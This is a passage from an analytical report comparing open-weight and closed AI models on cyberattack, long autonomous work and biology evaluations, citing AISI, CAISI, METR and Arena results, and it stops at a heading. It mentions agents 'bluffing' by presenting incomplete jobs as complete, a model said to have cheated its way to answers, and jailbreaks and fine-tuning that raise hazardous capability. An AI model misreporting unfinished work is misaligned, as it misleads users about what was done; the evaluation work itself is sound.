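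Raschka uses the Progress Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew to 93 days only because 29 more days passed. Among earlier leading open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, which doesn't suggest a steady trend.

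Raschka requires an actual match in score, so the closest comparison is with Epoch's six-month figure, not its four-month one. Open-weight models may have caught up somewhat during 2026, but the different index and the recent Kimi release could also explain the shorter lag.

### What a composite can hide

A model's strengths can make up for its weaknesses in a composite score, as they can in an arena rating. If nine tests counted equally, a model could trail by 45 points on one and lose only five points overall. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Kimi K3 in July, the model ranked third on the firm's Intelligence Index, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It came first on a test of automating office software, but its hallucination rate, a measure of how readily a model makes up answers, was 51%. The previous version scored 13 points lower overall but had a lower hallucination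 rate, 39%.

The choice of tests also affects the size of a gap. In October 2025, o3 and GPT-5 were about six points apart on Epoch's index, both at medium reasoning effort. By May 2026, they were less than three points apart in Epoch's updated estimates, although neither model had changed. The gap between open and closed models was described in October as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5, but that comparison would now suggest a much smaller gap in points.

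General indices also don't give a separate figure for dangerous skills. Epoch has an index built only from cyber tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag there than Epoch's general estimate of four months.

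## How far behind are open models on cyber tasks?

By most measurements, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A lag of that length can mean a small or a very large difference in ability. In December 2026, the newest leading open-weight model matched a closed model from June in some simulated attacks, but it failed every attempt at a harder one, which two newer closed models solved in every run they completed.

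### Single skills and whole attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of this gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each covering one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would normally need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than that. Each model got five attempts at every task.

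Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI's range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which puts it nearly seven months behind. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among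 the best models at hacking even when it was new.

Both open-weight models therefore looked further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks, as one would expect if small weaknesses add up over many steps. But AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of what it was doing during a long task.

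### CAISI's ability scale

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines many tests into one rating for each model. It uses the simplest version of item response theory, which gives each model a single ability, *R*, and each task a single difficulty, *D*. Written in points, the formula is

$$P(\text{model solves task}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R - D)/400}}$$

Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, this lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests. The formula looks just like the arena's, and on both scales an extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. But a 40-point gap on one scale isn't equivalent to a 40-point gap on the other, because the arena measures the odds of winning a vote against another model and CAISI measures the odds of solving a task.

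In May 2026, CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds of success by about 14, but the gap in success rates depends on the task and almost disappears on easy ones. Under the rating formula, GPT-5.5 would solve 43% of tasks where V4 Pro solves 5%, 93% where V4 Pro solves half, and 99.6% where V4 Pro solves 95%.

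CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5. That figure is mostly not about hacking. The rating gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so cyber counts for a fifth of it. On CAISI's main hacking test, a collection of 285 difficult security puzzles, DeepSeek's model scored 32%, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. (CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the puzzles.)

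On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used unpublished material that DeepSeek had not seen. As an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones, CAISI isn't disinterested, but committing to the tests beforehand prevented it from picking the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

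CAISI's formula leaves out the slope that Ho and colleagues gave each benchmark in the Epoch Capabilities Index. It therefore assumes that a stronger model's advantage multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, whether in mathematics or hacking. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well, but some of CAISI's own results fit the assumption badly.

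### Nearly equal at science, far apart at hacking

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the open-weight model with three closed ones: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users since April. The table below compares GLM-5.2 with the best closed model on each test. ExploitBench gives models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and awards credit for each milestone toward a full exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack the browser.

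| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) | 35.8 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) | 31.2 |
| Olympiad science (FrontierScience) | 74.5% | 83.0% (Mythos Preview) | 8.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 91.4% | 95.5% (GPT-5.5) | 4.1 |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC) | 95.5% | 97.7% (Mythos Preview) | 2.2 |
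| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6% | 100.0% (GPT-5.5) | 1.4 |
| Competition mathematics (SMT) | 97.8% | 98.7% (GPT-5.5) | 0.9 |

The average difference is 3.4 percentage points on the five science and mathematics tests and 33.5 on the two hacking tests. The models would look almost equally capable from the last five rows alone. The science and mathematics gap is small in large part because those tests are saturated, meaning all the leading models get nearly every question right and the tests can no longer distinguish them.

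Saturation doesn't explain all of it, though. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's odds of reaching a milestone were almost five times GLM-5.2's. Mythos Preview would have scored about 98% on GPQA with the same advantage, but it scored 92.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%, so a higher score was possible. The calculation is rough, since tasks within a test vary in difficulty, but it suggests GLM-5.2 really was closer to Mythos Preview in science than in hacking.

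The pattern had already appeared in late 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition. On the hacking test Cybench, it scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored lower than Kimi K2 Thinking on MMLU-Pro (85.5%) but higher on Cybench (49.5%). The two open-weight models' hacking ranking reversed on a second test, CVE-Bench, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and gpt-oss 42.2%.

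CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall capability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, even though the largest differences in its scores were in hacking.

During those four months, in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. So an open-weight model that reached February's level in June was only four months behind, but it had not matched those jumps. AISI warned at the time that it could not use its estimate of 4 to 7 months to predict whether later open-weight models would do so.

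### Kimi K3 and the last step of an exploit

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation a week later. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). On the general arena board, where voters rate models, Kimi K3 is only 39 points behind the leader.

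The gap was wider still for arbitrary code execution, the most serious result of an exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leaders managed it for 20 on average. The tasks aren't independent, since all the flaws are in one piece of software, and a single missing technique could have blocked Kimi K3 every time. If so, the gap on this milestone could close suddenly once a developer taught a model that technique. The score of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with 41 independent tasks, where it would mean that the true success rate was probably below about 7%.

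On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of theirs.

Small differences in reliability at each step could produce results like these. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model's successes were independent, it would need 93% reliability at each step to finish one attempt in ten, and 99% to finish seven in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, and Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, more than the roughly 12 expected under these assumptions, so it probably got through many steps easily and failed at a few hard ones.

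UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run, and Kimi K3's rating on the combined hacking scale came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than other models'. The same test can also give slightly different results on different occasions. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one.

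The technology news site The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why a model that does so well in general is so poor at finishing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained its model on Claude's public answers would have few examples of advanced exploits to copy. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Moonshot's next open-weight model closed much of the gap within a few months.

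### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to company results reported in *ChinaTechNews*'s *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing software flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, so the CyberGym result doesn't show that it had caught up in general.

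Outside testers confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), likened the model to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells closed models and had restricted access to Mythos Preview on the grounds that others would soon match it. In September, CAISI made the more limited claim that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

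The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer, multistage attack scenarios. The model completed 3 of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3's launch. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

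Irregular also planted flaws in well-known public code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can help reveal what someone has changed. A high score on familiar software may therefore overstate a model's ability to find flaws in software it has never seen. Closed models also draw on memory in this way, so it doesn't necessarily distort the gap between open and closed models.

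Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training data so that the open release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, solved 85.7%, and Kimi K3 solved only 33.3%.

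All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (17, 19, 18 and 7), so the test may have had only 21 tasks. In that case, removing the hacking material lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be chance. The model apparently kept most of its new skill without the hacking material, perhaps because the skill came from better coding in general.

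AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about equal to the closed Mythos 5, which had come out in June. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the figures. On the first range, a 23-step attack on a small network with up-to-date antivirus, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On the second, which the models had to attack from outside, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, although it reached step 21. With so few attempts, these differences are weak evidence that either model is better.

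Neither model succeeded in 12 attempts at the third range, Zero Energy, where AISI had left no deliberate way in. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6 Astra must have existed when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot compared the two on a coding test. So on the day of its release, the best open-weight model was about four and a half months behind by AISI's count, and its gap on the hardest range available was the largest the test could measure.

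### Why the estimates differ

Two private groups have estimated the lag from larger collections of tasks. Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to estimate time horizons like METR's. It put open-weight models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. In October 2026, Barry reported that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on this index and matched the best closed models' scores from six to seven months earlier.

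| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, one of them hacking | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking tests | About 4 months |
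| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | About 4.5 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the mix of tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's five subjects, and GLM-5.2's lag was almost three months longer on AISI's long attack than on its short tasks. A developer can also train for one kind of hacking and neglect others, as GLM-5.3's uneven results suggest.

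The gap also depends on which closed model the tester uses for comparison. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 17 percentage points behind Opus 4.8, 19 behind GPT-5.5 and 36 behind Mythos Preview. Only selected users had access to Mythos Preview, so a tester who counted only generally available models would have found about half the gap. None of these comparisons can include models that companies haven't yet shown to outside testers, and including them would make every lag longer. Generally available models are the more relevant comparison for judging what open weights add to an attacker's options, while the best model in existence is more relevant for judging how much warning defenders have.

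Testers also measure the lag from different dates. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October and published the weights in November, so counting from the weights' release adds about two weeks to the lag. Epoch made its estimate two months after GLM-5.3 launched, and two months is a large part of a lag of six or seven months.

Estimates also depend on the token budget, which limits how much a model can read and write while it works on a task. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget grew from two million tokens to ten million. Lyptus estimates that hacking time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this increase equals about ten months of progress, more than any lag in the table. Testers normally give open-weight and closed models the same budget, so the budget distorts the gap only if one side benefits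 more from extra tokens. But estimates made with different budgets are hard to compare.

Doubling times can also be used to convert a lag in months into a rough gap in ability. UK AISI estimates that the length of hacking task models could handle doubled every 4.1 to 5.0 months before Mythos Preview, depending on which models it includes. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 3.3 times as long as the best open models can. Lyptus's lag equals its doubling time, so by its measure the closed models can handle tasks twice as long. Neither figure accounts for the jumps of April 2026.

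It is also unclear whether open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking and four months for general capability. CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite, with a smaller lag in hacking. Neither comparison is conclusive, because Epoch's estimates cover different models and dates, and CAISI's figures cover only one model.

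### Do the tests bring out the best in open models?

A common objection is that government testers underestimate open-weight models because they put too little work into elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, tools and settings that help a model perform its best. A model that writes long chains of reasoning may hit a token limit before it finishes an attack, and one that handles long conversations badly may need different software around it. AISI partly agrees, saying that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do because it made no special effort to tune the setup for them.

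Such tuning can raise scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. That prompt only specifies how the model should lay out its answer. A prompt or tool designed for hacking might help more.

Several results suggest that better elicitation alone wouldn't close the gap. When AISI raised the limit on short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. On ExploitBench, the difference between 0 and 20 full exploits out of 41 is too large for a modest underestimate to explain. Closed models may also be capable of more than their scores show, since GPT-5.3 Codex improved with a larger budget. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards so refusals wouldn't hide their skills, but it used the same standard software for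 every model.

The objection is much stronger if elicitation includes further training. Anyone with the weights can train the model more, and a developer's next release shows how much that can achieve. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. That training had more than doubled the model's exploit score two months after GLM-5.2 came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise Kimi K3 with much more training, and it solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test.

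In principle, a well-funded group could have done the same with the weights already public. Most criminals lack Z.ai's engineers, data and computers, so this probably matters more for government hacking teams. A test of an open-weight model as released measures the minimum its users can get from it, and the gap to the closed frontier can shrink without anyone releasing a new model.

### From autonomous attacks to help for attackers

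All of these tests measure what a model does alone. An attacker cares about uplift, which is how much more they can achieve with the model than without it, and a gap in autonomous success can be a poor predictor of uplift.

The gap between open and closed models may be smaller in how much they help experts than in what they can complete autonomously. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones. A novice would probably be stuck there too, but an expert might solve the hard step in an hour and let the model continue. GLM-5.2 could therefore save an expert about as much work as a closed model that reaches step 28, while only the closed model would get a novice close to the goal. Kimi K3 got partway through many exploits without finishing one, and an expert might likewise be able to complete them.

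Weaker models also benefit from cheap repeated attempts. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. A closed model that succeeds seven times in ten needs only two attempts to pass 90%. AISI estimated that a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. In AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successful attack cost about $42. Repetition doesn't help with a task that a model never solves, and it is riskier on a real network, where the first failed attempt might alert the owner. AISI's simulated ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

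What a model can do may matter more to a victim than how far it trails the best model. In a study that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already believes that nobody can keep AI's powerful hacking abilities out of malicious hands.

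Measuring uplift directly would take a controlled trial. Researchers would randomly assign people of similar skill to work with an open-weight model, a closed model or ordinary tools only, give them the same simulated target, and compare how far they got and how long they took. Including both novices and experts would show whether the two groups gain differently. The scores from AISI, CAISI, Lyptus and Epoch can't replace such a trial, because none compares people working with a model to people working without one.

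## How far behind are open models on long autonomous work and in biology?

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability, but AISI warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about the others. The most direct comparisons between open-weight and closed models on long autonomous work are a year old. For biology, the evidence on recent open-weight models is little more than a remark that one of them is a few months behind.

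### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can handle. The tasks, more than a hundred of them, come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of the successful attempts. Each AI model then gets six runs at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

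$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people timed were also new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

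The first results showed open-weight models well behind the frontier. METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 had about the same autonomous capability as frontier models from late 2024.

The best comparison between models of the same date comes from 19 November 2025, when METR added Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its results. Kimi's time horizon was about 58 minutes, and the OpenAI model's was 2 hours 42 minutes, or 2.8 times as long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was five times Kimi's. Kimi was roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which puts it more than eight months behind closed models.

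These estimates are imprecise. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5. Even if Kimi's 58 minutes were exact, Opus 4.5's horizon could be from 2 to 21 times as long. Some of the error probably cancels because both models took tests from the same collection, but it is much clearer that Opus 4.5 leads than by how much.

Errors in the human times matter less for this comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task's time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, so the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. The horizons' doubling rate also changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so lags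 in months should be fairly robust.

However, equal ratios between time horizons don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons of Kimi K2 Thinking and its closed rivals were all above that range, so the difference between them probably reflects a substantial difference in ability.

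The bigger problem is that the comparison is old. Between December 2025 and May 2026, METR added eight closed models to its results and no open-weight ones. It says it has limited capacity and doesn't try to cover every release. Open-weight models are also harder to test, because METR keeps many of its tasks private and has to find a host that runs the model reliably without storing data.

The tests are also running out of hard tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had already noted that results were becoming more sensitive to how they were analysed, and that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that capabilities relevant to AI R&D had become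 harder to measure. If the best closed model is above the 16-hour limit and the best open-weight one is below it, these tasks can show that a gap exists but not how large it is.

### How small differences in reliability grow

In long autonomous work, as in a cyberattack with many steps, a model that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*.

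| Steps in the task | Finished at 99% per step | Finished at 98% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% |

A model's horizon, the length in steps of the tasks it completes half the time, is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, from 34 steps at a 2% error rate to 69 at 1%.

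The same arithmetic shows why a chat rating could miss a large difference in time horizon. Suppose models make task-ending mistakes at a constant rate for each minute the work would take a human. With a horizon of 58 minutes, Kimi K2 Thinking would get 98.8% of one-minute steps right, and Opus 4.5 would get 99.8%. Someone who saw a single answer from each would rarely notice the difference. On a four-hour task, Kimi would succeed 6% of the time, and Opus 4.5 would succeed 56% of the time.

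Real failures are less random than this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were an independent coin flip, all six would agree on only 3% of tasks. So much of the failure comes from particular obstacles that a model can't get past, rather than from accumulated slips. Models can also notice and correct their mistakes, which the formula ignores. A gap on long tasks may therefore come from a missing skill as well as from lower reliability, and we can't tell the two apart from time horizons alone.

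### An unpublished software test

CAISI has newer results from PortBench, which tests a related kind of work. The model gets a working command-line program and must rebuild it in another programming language. Its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. CAISI has never published the test, so developers can't tune their models to it. SWE-bench Verified is public, and each of its 489 problems requires a change to an existing program.

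| Model | PortBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 41.7% ± 4.5 | 75.3% ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 43.8% ± 5.4 | 73.6% ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% ± 4.0 | 87.1% ± 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% ± 2.6 | 81.0% ± 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1% ± 2.5 | 89.6% ± 1.4 |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 percentage points on the public test and by 36 on the unpublished one. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on its own software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

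The contrast fits Epoch AI's suggestion that open-weight developers tune their models more to public tests, but Opus 4.8's results support it less than GPT-5.5's do. Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 grows from 12 points on the public test to 19 on PortBench, but its odds of passing a check are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both, so a harder test alone could explain the larger lead. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on PortBench. But GPT-5.5 also goes from trailing Opus 4.8 by 6 points to leading it by 17, so at least part of the contrast comes from GPT-5.5 being unusually good at porting software. The odds are only a rough guide because the checks within one task aren't independent.

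Whatever the cause, an evaluator who used only SWE-bench Verified would have underestimated how far both open-weight models trailed GPT-5.5 at rebuilding a whole program.

### Agent Arena

On June 4, 2026, Arena opened Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agent work. It uses the jobs that people bring to the site's agent mode, such as writing code, researching a question or producing a spreadsheet. The site assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens, rather than asking users to compare two answers.

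At launch, Arena scored five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the model fixed what the user corrected
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

For each signal, a model's "net improvement" is its average outcome minus the average across all the models. The headline figure is the mean of these net improvements over the signals. Because the assignment is random, no model gets systematically easier jobs.

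Around October 20, 2026, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at +20.35%, GPT-6 Astra at +15.15% and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at +5.13%. The list seems to omit any model that a cheaper one beats, so it could be missing an open-weight model that is stronger but more expensive than DeepSeek's. *Kimi K3 (Max) Claims Top Spot Among Open-Weight Models* reported +9.75% for Kimi K3 in July, although the pool of models behind the average has changed since. The gap between the best closed and best open-weight models in October was therefore at most about 15 points.

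We can compare that figure with a Text Arena gap if we assume that net improvement is a difference in success rates, and that voters pick the successful result or flip a coin when both models succeed or both fail. The better model's win rate would then be 50% plus half the difference in success rates. A 15-point difference gives a win rate of about 58%, or roughly 53 arena points, compared with 39 on Text Arena in late November. The agent gap therefore looks only modestly larger than the chat gap, though the conversion is crude because some of the signals aren't success rates.

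Open models are also close to closed ones in other results on everyday agent work. GLM-5.2 entered Agent Arena in tenth place in June, near Claude Opus 4.8 with its thinking mode off, according to Arena (2026). Kimi K3 later ranked first among all models for tasks that users marked as successful, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (Max) Tops Open-Weight Models in Agent Arena*. In July, Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 at 1,668 on GDPval-AA, its test of agentic work, above Opus 4.8 (1,600) and GPT-5.5 (1,494) but 92 points below Claude Fable 5.

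These are good results for open-weight models, and they are evidence against the idea that closed models have a huge lead at every kind of agent work. They are weaker evidence about long tasks. In one week, Arena's sessions averaged about 16 tool calls, and fewer than 3% had very long chains of them. Over 16 steps, models that are 99% and 98% reliable at each step would finish 85% and 72% of tasks, a much smaller relative difference than over 100 steps. Users can also approve unfinished work. Arena found that agents occasionally present an incomplete job as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

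The early scoring may also have hidden part of the closed models' lead. Until September 30, the correction signal gave models credit for fixing mistakes but not for avoiding them, and Arena says the newest frontier models need correcting less often. Until October 12, the signal for failed commands excluded sessions in which nothing went wrong. GLM-5.2's and Kimi K3's summer placings predate these changes.

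### Biology tests

SaferAI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 covered both biology and hacking. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas. The article gives no scores and no separate lag for biology, so the result is hard to use. "A few months" could mean a trivial difference in biology or a large one.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions to test how readily it would answer, but didn't grade the answers for accuracy. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

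GLM-5.2 scored close to the best closed models on science tests that include biology, and Ren and colleagues found that knowledge of hazardous biology closely follows general capability. Together, these results indirectly suggest that open-weight models aren't far behind in textbook biology, though working out why an experiment failed is a different skill.

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros et al., 2025) measures something closer to that practical skill. Its 322 questions cover problems that come up in laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

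CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model eight months newer than o3. If virology skill keeps pace with general capability, a good open-weight model may now do better on this test than most of those experts did. This is a guess that would need to be checked by running the test. If it is right, an open-weight model could be far behind the best closed one and still answer questions about fixing laboratory problems better than most people who might misuse it.

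The most direct comparison of open and closed models in biology comes from OpenAI and is over a year old. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025, the company trained it further to find out how capable someone with the weights could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Even after that training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was then almost four months old, and was at most marginally better at biology than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer, but unlike tests of a model as released, this one examined what a determined user could achieve.

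### Trials with people

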